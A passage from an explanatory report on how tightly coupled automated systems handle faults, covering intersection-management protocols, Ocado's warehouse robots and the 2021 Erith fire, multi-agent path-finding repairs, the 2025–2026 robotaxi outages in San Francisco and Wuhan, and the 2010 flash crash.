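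Delay matters more when a car goes rogue. In the formula, a tenth of a second of delay adds about 0.013 seconds per car, because the manager still has a rough position for every car. Under R2IM, the same delay adds at least a tenth of a second, because the other cars keep driving towards the hazard at full speed until the warning arrives. Better control can shrink the allowance for ordinary error to almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce the 1.25 seconds of braking distance. Only stronger brakes, lower speeds or a reliable way of steering around the obstacle would reduce that.

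### Getting the other cars to watch

R2IM also depends on a trustworthy manager. If an intruder controls the manager and gives two cars the same slot, the cameras do not help. *NWADE* (Kang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) tries to cover this case by having the cars check the manager and one another.

The manager publishes every car's travel plan in a signed record that links each new batch of plans to the one before, so the manager can't secretly show different plans to different cars. Every car checks the plans for conflicts, watches its neighbours with its own sensors, and reports any that depart from their plans. The manager confirms a report with its cameras or by a majority vote of nearby cars, then sends out evacuation plans that route traffic around the rogue car. If the manager doesn't respond or its plans conflict, each car leaves the intersection by the safest route it can find and warns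 the others.

In simulations with up to ten malicious cars and an honest manager, the system detected every departure from a plan. When the manager colluded with the malicious cars, normal cars had a better than 80% chance of detecting it. False reports triggered needless evacuations in up to 14% of cases when ten cars and the manager were malicious. These percentages are rough because Kang and colleagues ran only ten rounds for each kind of attack.

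Detection took less than 0.36 seconds, in which a car at 80 km/h travels 8 metres. The researchers consider this enough room for the other cars to avoid danger, which seems optimistic, because their simulated cars brake at no more than 3 m/s² and need more than 80 metres to stop from that speed. Whether a car can avoid a crash depends on the gaps in the underlying schedule and on whether there is somewhere to swerve. The reported results cover attack detection but do not include a count of crashes avoided.

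The finding that NWADE leaves throughput almost unchanged is less impressive than it sounds. NWADE barely affects normal traffic because it gives cars information without adding space between them, and they still need space to act on that information.

Kang and colleagues also estimate that a car would have to evacuate on its own only about 0.1% of the time. They assume that each nearby car has a 10% chance of being under an attacker's control and that the attacker needs eleven of the twenty cars in range to win a vote. 10% multiplied by itself eleven times is negligible, so nearly all of the 0.1% is the assumed chance that the manager is compromised. But this calculation treats the eleven break-ins as independent, and an attacker who found one flaw in software that all eleven cars run could use it to compromise them all.

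### Proofs for other kinds of fault

*A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden, 2024) describes a design with no manager to attack. Each car that reaches the front of its lane broadcasts its lane and its intended move. The lanes take turns having first priority, and a car goes only if it knows that its path is compatible with those of all higher-priority cars that might go. If it receives no broadcast from a lane, it allows for any move that a car there could safely make.

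The three researchers prove that no two cars with conflicting paths go at the same time and that every car eventually gets through, even when some radios fail permanently or drop messages. They also prove that the protocol is optimal in the sense that no other safe protocol using the same messages can behave identically until some moment and then let additional cars through. If no car can broadcast at all, the best possible protocol is essentially a traffic light.

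This approach to robustness is appealing because cars wait longer only when a message is missing, whereas R2IM keeps its wide gaps all the time. But "faulty" here means a faulty radio. The model rules out mechanical failures that block a lane and assumes that a car that goes always makes the move it planned. Alpturer and colleagues leave drivers who cheat to cross earlier for future work. The proof therefore doesn't cover stalled cars or cars that lie, which are the cases R2IM was built for.

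*Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management* (Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets the designer directly set the trade-off between safety and efficiency. The system expresses the traffic rules as logical statements about time, such as "always stay on the road" and "eventually reach the exit". It then computes every combination of position, speed and time from which a car can still obey them. Each car reserves a corridor within that set, and a *safety filter* gives the car the range of acceleration and braking that keeps it in the corridor.

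The designer chooses how long a time window the car has to exit. A longer window gives the car more freedom and tolerates more uncertainty about what it will do, but the corridor then takes up more of the intersection and blocks the cars behind. If the window is too short, there may be no way through. With a 2-second window, computing a corridor took between 1.2 and 2.6 seconds, and computing the acceleration limits took less than 2 milliseconds. These results come from simulations with at most three vehicles, and the guarantee holds for cars that respect the limits they receive.

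More recent work covers a somewhat wider range of faults. *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination* (2023) describes a scheme without a central manager that is meant to prevent collisions despite attacks and uncooperative cars, and supports it with simulations. *A Robust Cooperative Vehicle Coordination Framework for Intersection Crossing* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that plans for uncertainty about where the cars are and, when radio capacity is short, updates the cars in the most urgent situations first. Its safety guarantee is probabilistic. In *CoSafe* (2026), each automated car makes its own plan, and a roadside unit checks the plans for collisions, stop-signal violations, deadlocks and stalling. The unit sends replacement plans only to the cars whose plans are unsafe.

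Systems still use physical buffers alongside all this checking. The five model cars in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* had a safety buffer of 30 centimetres, which they could cover in 0.6 seconds at top speed.

A software defect common to many cars could violate R2IM's condition that only one vehicle goes rogue at a time. Suppose a faulty update causes every car of a popular make to brake late. In the first emergency, R2IM would order several of those cars to stop at once, and each one that failed to stop as ordered would be another rogue.

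## Warehouse robots that follow one shared plan

Signal-free intersections are still experimental, but some commercial warehouses already run large fleets of robots on a single plan. One is at Erith, in south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado assembles customers' orders. *Hives of activity*, a 2020 article in the engineering magazine Ingenia, describes two storage grids there, each the size of three football pitches with more than 1,700 robots. The robots travel on rails above stacks of bins, lift out the bins needed for an order and carry them to picking stations.

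A central program plans every movement and contacts each robot ten times a second. Robots pass one another at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres between them. Paul Clarke, Ocado's chief technology officer at the time, told the magazine that "there is no way we could achieve the required throughput" if each robot chose its own route and avoided the others. He gave no figures for how much slower such a grid would be, so this is an engineer's judgement, but he had to make the system profitable on groceries with an average price of £2.

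For safety, a robot also needs clearance to move to a new location, and when it leaves a square, it reports that another robot may enter. If it breaks down, it never sends that report, so the others stay out. According to Ingenia, this prevents collisions even after a sudden breakdown, and the other robots take over the work while engineers repair the broken one off the grid. The rule is less effective against a robot that fails to stop, because a robot at full speed travels 80 centimetres between messages.

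### The fire of July 2021

Ten months after the article appeared, three robots collided on the Erith grid and started a fire. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reports that 15 fire engines and about 100 firefighters responded. The Brigade was called at 12:42 on 16 July and had the fire under control by 02:17 the next morning. Around 800 staff had left before firefighters arrived, and no injuries were reported.

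The fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, and the sprinklers worked. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the limited damage to the company's fire-control measures, many of which it had added after a 2019 safety review.

The commercial damage was much larger than the physical damage. Ocado Group's *Ocado Retail Q3 Trading Statement* (2021) estimates that the company lost about 300,000 orders, worth £35 million, in the roughly six weeks to 29 August, even after other warehouses had taken on extra work. Erith normally handled around 150,000 orders a week, according to The Grocer, and it was sending out some orders again within a week, so the closure itself explains at most half of the loss. The rest occurred while staff cleared damaged stock, refilled the bins and gradually increased the number of orders to full capacity.

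The company's chief executive, Tim Steiner, explained part of the cause to financial analysts that September, according to Ocado Group's *Earnings Call Transcript*. Earlier tests had shown that the robots could withstand the kind of collision that occasionally happens. At Erith, two robots collided and then hit a third, and the impact penetrated something it should not have. Only older robots had this weakness. Steiner did not say why the first two collided. The fault could have been in a robot, the radio link or the central program, so there is no good evidence that tight spacing caused the crash.

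Ocado did run its older robots more slowly and with slightly more space around them afterwards, while its engineers prepared two small hardware changes. This slightly reduced capacity. Steiner expected the robots to run exactly as before once the changes were in place, by the end of November. So in the long run, Ocado relied on robots that could collide without starting a fire, rather than on wider spacing. The company still uses tight central control. Ocado Group (2026) reports more than 17,000 robots across its warehouses, and its software still contacts them ten times a second.

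An earlier fire destroyed Ocado's warehouse at Andover in Hampshire in February 2019. It started when an electrical fault in a battery charging unit set fire to a robot's plastic lid, according to BBC News' *Ocado warehouse fire in Andover started by electrical fault*. The fire had nothing to do with coordination, but it led to the safety review that probably helped to save Erith.

### Multi-agent path finding

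Computer scientists call the planning problem behind such a grid *multi-agent path finding*. The task is to find a path for every agent across a shared map so that they can all move at once without colliding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out the standard definitions. The map is a network of points, such as the squares of a grid, and time passes in equal turns. In each turn, an agent either moves to a neighbouring point or waits. Two agents may not occupy the same point in the same turn, and most versions also forbid two neighbours from swapping places.

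The *makespan* is the number of turns until the last agent reaches its destination. Another common measure, the *sum of costs*, adds up the turns each agent takes to reach its own. If three robots arrive after 4, 6 and 9 turns, the makespan is 9 and the sum of costs is 19. The first robot could arrive five turns later without changing the makespan, as long as it didn't block the others, but the sum of costs would rise to 24.

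Many versions of the problem let an agent enter a point in the same turn that another leaves it. Robots can then follow one another with no gap between them, so a robot delayed by a single turn immediately blocks the one behind it.

### What one lost turn can cost

Fioravantes, Knop and colleagues (2025), in *When Agents Break Down in Multiagent Path Finding*, ask how much damage one such pause can do. In their smallest example, a blue robot has to pass through a square that is the red robot's destination. In the two-turn schedule, Blue goes through the square in the first turn and Red arrives in the second. If Blue loses its first turn, both robots try to enter the square in the second. If Red gets in first, it stays there permanently and Blue can never reach its destination, so no feasible schedule remains.

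This result depends on the harsh assumptions that the robots keep following the old plan despite the delay and that an adversary decides who wins each contested square. If Red waited one turn, both robots would arrive by turn three.

In a larger example, the disruption is harder to foresee. Three robots circle a triangle of squares, each moving into the square that the next one is leaving. If one loses a turn, the other two must also wait, and all three reach their next crossing late, just as other robots are due to pass through it. If the adversary lets the crossing robots go first, the schedule takes 11 turns instead of 9. With longer streams of crossing robots, the same single pause can delay the schedule by any number of turns.

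After the pause, a central planner might try to keep the original finishing time by choosing which other robots should wait. Fioravantes and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any choice of waits would work, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every large case.

The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a map. The puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each variable becomes a pair of robots, either of which can wait one turn without finishing late. After the malfunction, exactly one robot in each pair has to wait, and which one waits represents whether the variable is true or false. Each condition becomes another robot, which finishes on time only if at least one of the robots representing a value that satisfies the condition has waited. The robots can therefore keep the original finishing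 time only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for repairing schedules would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

Keeping the delay small is much easier than avoiding it entirely. Under a rule called Check Before Moving, a robot checks the next square before entering it. If a delayed robot is still there or is about to enter, a robot that is on time waits one turn and then counts as delayed too. If one robot malfunctions once, for one turn, the whole schedule finishes at most one turn late.

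A robot would have to wait twice only if it met another delayed robot at the same square. But both would be exactly one turn behind, so the original plan must have sent them to that square at the same time, which a collision-free plan never does.

A proposed way to handle several malfunctions is to put a counter on each square that records how many robots have visited it. The plan specifies how many robots should visit the square before each one, and a robot enters only when the counter matches that number and the square is empty. A robot that arrives early therefore waits for any late robot that was due there first. With k one-turn malfunctions, the schedule finishes at most k turns late, whether the malfunctions affect one robot or several.

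The worst-case bound is less impressive than it first appears, because halting every robot for one turn would also make the schedule just one turn late. But the local rules let robots that the delay does not affect keep moving, and nobody has to send a message to the whole fleet. Fioravantes and colleagues prove their bounds but do not test the rules in a simulated or real warehouse. Their model also covers only robots that pause, not robots that move into a square they should have stayed out of, as may have happened at Erith.

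### Plans with a buffer built in

Another approach is to allow for delays in the plan. A plan is *k-robust* if it stays free of collisions even when every robot falls up to k steps behind. The planner ensures this by keeping each square empty for at least k steps after a robot is due to leave it.

*Robust Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery with Delays* (Lodigiani, Basilico and Amigoni, 2023) tested ways to handle robot delays in simulated warehouses where new deliveries keep arriving. The planner reserves the square where a robot should be and the k squares before and after it on its path. If a robot falls further behind than this buffer allows and gets in another's way, the program replans. With k = 0 there is no buffer and the fleet relies entirely on replanning, so the experiment directly compares preventing conflicts with replanning when they occur.

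The table shows one setting, with 12 robots on a grid of 25 by 17 squares. They made 50 deliveries, and each robot lost ten steps at random moments. The figures are averages over 100 runs.

| k | Makespan | Change from k = 0 | Replans per run | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265.2 steps | none | 19.0 | 2.9 s |
| 1 | 269.8 steps | +1.7% | 4.2 | 3.3 s |
| 2 | 274.8 steps | +3.6% | 1.2 | 4.8 s |
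| 3 | 279.0 steps | +5.2% | 0.2 | 7.3 s |
| 4 | 290.6 steps | +9.6% | 0.04 | 10.8 s |

The first step of buffer removes more than three quarters of the replans and adds under 2% more time, but the fourth adds almost 12 steps to every run and avoids only about one replan every seven runs. Warehouse size also matters. In a smaller warehouse with only four robots, a four-step buffer lengthened the makespan by about 20%.

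With 24 robots in the larger warehouse, a one-step buffer shortened the makespan by about 1.5%. When each robot lost 50 steps instead of ten, the improvement was about 4%. Lodigiani and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so the smaller difference could be chance. But a crowded fleet could plausibly lose more time to constant replanning than to a small buffer.

Every run included delays, so these percentages reflect both the performance lost to the buffer and the performance it preserved. If the robots were always on time, the buffer would presumably cause a larger net loss.

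The researchers also tried limiting the probability of a collision on each path instead of reserving a fixed number of steps, but this worked less well. In the setting shown in the table, the strictest version still needed 3.8 replans per run, about as many as a one-step buffer, but took 25% longer than the unbuffered plan. Part of the reason is that it planned for delays about three times as frequent as they really were, which made it more cautious than necessary.

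Neither kind of buffer can handle a robot that stops permanently, so Lodigiani and colleagues assume that someone removes or repairs it within a finite time.

### Repairing the plan after a delay

A system can handle a late robot without first making a new plan. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) describes a central server that keeps a list of which movements have to finish before others can start. If two robots are due to cross the same square, the server doesn't tell the second to enter until the first has reported leaving. This prevents collisions and deadlocks however late a robot is, as long as it eventually moves. In the physical demonstration, the seven robots could not see or communicate with one another, and each had only a bumper to detect obstacles.

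This way of keeping robots safe can be slow, because they stick to the planned order even when it no longer makes sense. If the robot that should go first is badly delayed, the robots behind it wait in turn, and in extreme cases the delay spreads through the whole fleet. A new plan could send the others ahead or by another route, but computing one takes time and may not help.

Zahrádka and colleagues therefore had the server repeatedly estimate how long each robot would wait for others and compare this with its wait in the original plan. When any robot's extra wait exceeded two seconds, the server requested a new plan. They tested this in 1,300 simulations with 5 to 25 robots on four maps. In each, an unexpected obstacle, such as a person walking into the robots' area, blocked one robot's path for seven seconds.

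The server requested a new plan in about a third of the experiments. In those cases, replanning removed 27% of the total extra travel time that the obstacle had caused across all the robots. Replanning at a random moment removed only 7%. The server kept the old plan in the other two thirds, where a new one would have made little difference.

Even well-timed replanning thus left almost three quarters of the disruption in place, unsurprisingly, since a new plan cannot recover time that a robot has already lost. In two cases, replanning at a random moment left the fleet worse off than if it had kept the old plan, because the new plan made another robot depend on the one that was still blocked.

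Computing time is another weakness. Half of the new plans the server requested took no more than 0.08 seconds to compute, but the average was 8.4 seconds, longer than the blockage itself, and the hardest cases took up to 90 seconds. A faster, less exact planner would help, but the robots would still need a safe way to wait for it to finish. Besides repairing plans, Zahrádka and colleagues made all of them 1-robust from the start, because without that buffer the server's waiting rule would have slowed the robots down even when none were late.

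A simpler repair keeps every robot on its original path and only adds waits. *Introducing Delays in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Kottinger, Geft and colleagues, 2023) shows that a shorter wait can cause more delay overall. In one example, a robot that waits for one step gets in the way of a second robot, which then has to let a line of 100 others pass. If the first robot waits for two steps instead, no other robot has to stop. The paper also proves that finding the smallest number of added waits is hard in the worst case, as is getting arbitrarily close to it.

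Typical cases were much easier. The researchers delayed one robot in fleets of up to 1,000 on nine standard maps, then searched for the best repair with a well-known exact method. Even in the largest fleets, successful repairs added only 3 to 11 waits on average, depending on the map, while halting every other robot for one step would have added up to 999. When the robots kept their paths, the method succeeded in 33% to 97% of cases, usually after 4 to 23 seconds of computing. It almost always failed when it had to find completely new paths within the three-minute limit.

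The advantage shrank when many robots were late at once. With ten simultaneous delays among 600 robots, the exact method found a repair within a minute in 32% of cases, and with 50 delays it never did. A faster approximate method repaired every plan when 50 robots were delayed, but its first solutions added more than 550 waits on average. Using the rest of the minute to improve them reduced the average to about 370.

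## Robotaxi fleets that depend on shared services

Each robotaxi, or driverless taxi, steers and brakes using its own sensors and computer and keeps an ordinary distance from the traffic around it, rather than following a joint plan like the one in Ocado's warehouses. But all the cars in a fleet rely on the same services, such as a mobile data link, programs on the company's servers, maps, and staff who help remotely when a car can't decide what to do. Large numbers of robotaxis came to a halt in traffic on one evening in San Francisco in December 2025 and on another in Wuhan, central China, in March 2026.

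### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan, its largest fleet in China, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). On the evening of 31 March, many of them stopped where they were, some in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

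*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account from one passenger, Lu Guanggu. His car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. The app still showed the trip as active, and nobody answered his calls to customer service. After about half an hour, a recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded, so it could evidently still drive, at least by then. The trip usually takes 20 minutes but took nearly two hours.

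Another passenger had an easier time, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The passenger saw an on-screen message that help would arrive within five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. When the passenger pressed the SOS button, though, an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said it was fine to get out.

Police said that a "system failure" had probably caused the outage and reported no injuries. Wang and heise's *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan* both mention videos of vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, so some collisions very probably happened. Neither cites police confirmation, and there is no reliable count.

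### What probably stopped the cars

An official at Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that the authorities would publish their findings. By early September, according to FintecDaily, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed, so every explanation of the mechanism is an inference.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and the company's servers was a more likely cause of a simultaneous stop than the driving software. A Chinese commentary published 100 days after the outage, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact, without giving a source, that the cars lost their link to the server, which triggered a "minimum risk" routine that stopped them on the spot. This explanation fits what both passengers heard, although a recorded message and a customer service agent are weak evidence about a technical fault. A wrong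 command from the server or a bad software update could also have stopped many cars at once.

It is also unclear why the known stoppages involve only about a tenth of the fleet. The other cars may have been parked or connected in some other way, or the count may be too low.

Under any of these explanations, a component the cars shared failed and stopped them, even though each car could drive itself. The fleet had already had smaller problems. FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars stalled and blocked traffic in Wuhan in July 2024, and that a map fault interrupted the service the following month.

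### How Chinese regulators responded

On 14 April, three ministries told local authorities to inspect their own trials of automated vehicles, supervise them more closely and improve their emergency response (CGTN, *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles*, 2026). The ministries also planned a system to evaluate safety at national, local and company level (Digital Policy Alert, *measures to strengthen intelligent connected vehicle supervision*, 2026).

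Two weeks later, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter in reporting that regulators had stopped issuing new permits for highly automated vehicles (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, The Star, 2026). Companies could not add cars to their fleets, start new trials or expand to new cities, and Baidu's service in Wuhan was at a standstill during the investigation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

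Some cities resumed issuing permits after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to a second Bloomberg article, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) adds that the new permits covered only testing at first, and that each city had to carry out its own safety evaluation before issuing them.

A halt to new permits limits how many more cars a single fault could stop, but it doesn't reduce existing fleets' dependence on shared services. A draft national standard addresses that dependence more directly. According to 凤凰网, it requires a car to handle the situation with its own systems if communication becomes unstable or remote help fails. The industry ministry published a version for comment in February, before the outage, so the outage did not prompt the standard, though it may have affected the wording.

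### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. Waymo confirmed press reports that cars got stuck at junctions while requests for remote help piled up.

A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes it also sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

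Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, a more detailed timeline. The cars had no notable trouble in the first hours of the power cut. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

The company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco, which covered a city hearing on the stoppages in March 2026. Even if all 70 had been on duty and worked on nothing else, there would have been up to 12 cars in the affected area for each assistant. On an ordinary day, one assistant can serve many cars because few need help at the same moment, which saves a great deal compared with putting a driver in each car. But a power cut across a third of the city made many cars need help at once.

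Long waits build up when requests arrive even slightly faster than assistants can answer them. Suppose 70 assistants each spend two minutes on a request, so together they answer 35 a minute. Few cars wait long if 30 requests arrive each minute, but if 40 arrive, the queue grows by five cars a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes almost nine minutes to reach an assistant.

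Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The figure counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. It also includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car.

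Even a small number of stuck cars can do serious harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a disabled Waymo car blocked it. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The agency considers this an undercount because staff were busy with the emergency, but it also warns that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

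The people who could have cleared the road were overloaded too. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning six months earlier, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency and got no effective response.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation broadly supports that view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. It is now adapting them to its current fleet size.

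### Flat batteries on 4 July 2026

Just over six months later, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in gridlock after the Independence Day fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge, and this time several ran out of charge and had to wait for a tow. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) cites the television station NBC Bay Area for this account.

A battery that easily lasts through a normal day may run out when a jam keeps a car from finishing its trip or reaching a charger, and the dead car then adds to the jam. The size of the battery reserve is inferred from the outcome, and the evidence for this episode is much thinner than for the power cut. The episode is also a weaker example of shared dependence, because the cars were all affected by a blocked road rather than a failed company service.

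### Why wider gaps would not have helped

In Dresner and Stone's simulated intersection, other cars drove into the stalled one. Wide gaps between cars, like Khayatian's, can prevent such collisions. In Wuhan, the stopped cars were scattered across the city, and one car stopping did not cause the next to stop. Doubling the distance between vehicles would have given those behind a stopped car more time to brake, but just as many cars would have been left standing in the road.

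In San Francisco, the trouble began when the remote staff were overloaded, but stopped cars then held up others. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. He also speculates that poor handling of the queue can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would.

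In these cases, slack is useful in the shared service and in what a car can do without it. More remote staff would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, but they might not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had lost their connection to staff. Smith similarly argues that the power cut could have left Waymo's cars with no remote help if it had also brought down the mobile networks.

### Stopping as a fallback

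A *minimal risk condition* is the state an automated car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The simplest one is a stop. In Dresner and Stone's design, a car that receives no reply from the intersection manager stays out of the intersection, and the only harm is a delay. Waymo's cars followed a similar rule at dark traffic lights, and it may well have prevented crashes. But a car that waits in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it, including ambulances, and on a fast road another vehicle may hit it.

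Smith wants the industry's standard definitions to set a minimum for what counts as an acceptable condition. Under those definitions, a Level 4 car handles its own failures within the conditions it is built for, while a Level 3 car needs a person ready to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, to wait for remote help.

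Zhu thinks cars in an outage like Wuhan's should ideally pull over to the roadside. This is reasonable if only the data link has failed, because the sensors, steering and brakes still work and the car can look for a safe place to stop. If the driving software is at fault, crossing two lanes of traffic to reach the roadside could be more dangerous than stopping in place. A good fallback therefore has to distinguish between these faults. It also has to work when a hundred cars use it at once, since they may all need somewhere to park.

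### What the operators changed

Since December, Waymo has added an alert that warns the company when cars suddenly send more requests to remote staff about dark traffic lights, so it can react sooner. Staff can now also mark a region as being in a blackout, which reduces the number of requests. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026), Waymo's product director, Chinmay Jain, says that cars in such a region no longer need to contact remote staff at dark lights.

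This reduces the demand for help instead of adding staff. It should work well in another power cut, but less well in an emergency that puts the cars in situations Waymo has not prepared them for. At the March hearing, Waymo also described more training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would increase capacity. SFMTA has asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them.

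Baidu has disclosed much less. Residents saw its cars on Wuhan's roads again from early July, some with safety drivers. By August, passengers could book rides in a few outlying districts, though FintecDaily reported that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. On 18 August, the company updated its terms of service to list network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they book.

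## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital failure

Waymo could suspend its service when its cars got stuck in San Francisco, but no single company controls all the trading in a stock market. An exchange matches buyers with sellers and can halt trading, while each firm decides for itself what to trade, with no joint plan. The firms are still tightly coupled because their programs monitor the same prices and react to them in fractions of a second.

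The slack in a market is the willingness of others to take the opposite side of a trade. Part of it is visible in the *order book*, the exchange's list of offers waiting to trade. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reports that in early May 2010 an average of about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price in the futures market where the flash crash began. Anyone who suddenly sold 600 would have had to accept a slightly lower price for the last 100. The paper also draws on economic theory to explain why such slack is thin. Standing ready to buy at all times is expensive, so professional traders keep less capacity than a rare, very large sale would need. In that market, nobody had a duty to keep buying when prices fell.

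The programs at fault in 2010 and 2012 followed fixed rules. As far as the official accounts show, neither failure involved machine learning.

### The large sale of 6 May 2010

The staffs of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises their report at length. The report centres on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth a little over $50,000. SPY, a fund whose shares trade on the stock market, tracks the same index, so the two prices normally move together.

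The day began badly because of fears about Greek government debt. By 2:30 pm in New York, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down about 2.5%. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion, so the market had lost more than half of its visible capacity to absorb selling before the large sale started.

At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of this size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that factored in price and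 time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

The first buyers probably included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very large numbers of contracts but hold few of them for long. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes, they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the price fell by about 3%.

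The selling program reacted to this extra volume by selling faster. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves, even if nobody new wants to keep them.

In a simplified calculation, the strength of the feedback depends on how often fast traders resell the contracts. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute regardless of what the program does. If every contract the program sells goes straight to a long-term buyer, its sales under the 9% rule settle at about 990 a minute. If fast traders resell each contract five times within the minute, the program's sales settle at about 1,960. With eleven resales, the program sells more every minute until it finishes the order or trading stops.

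In the 15 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Each contract evidently changed hands often, though the investigators did not report how often. The price fell another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Buy orders worth $58 million were left, less than 1% of the morning's level.

The fall also spread to the stock market. Some firms bought the newly cheap E-minis and at once sold SPY or the underlying shares. This trading normally keeps the prices in line, but here it transferred the selling pressure to SPY and the shares. In four and a half minutes, the E-mini lost more than 5% and SPY more than 6%.

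### A five-second pause and a second crisis

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is meant to interrupt cascades of *stop orders*, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. When the exchange's system finds that a chain of stop orders would push the price outside a set range (six index points at the time), it stops matching trades, though traders can still add, change or cancel orders. The market then reopens with an auction like the one that starts each trading day.

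Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by about 2:51, at more than 7,000 a minute, while prices were rising. Since this faster selling did little visible damage once buyers had returned, the program's selling cannot explain the fall without the earlier shortage of buyers.

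A separate crisis in individual shares began at about 2:45. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive losses. The sudden fall triggered many of these pauses at about the same time, and some firms then stayed out of the market or offered to buy much less. As with robotaxis that stop when they lose their connection, a response that is safe for one member of a system can cause trouble when many members use it together.

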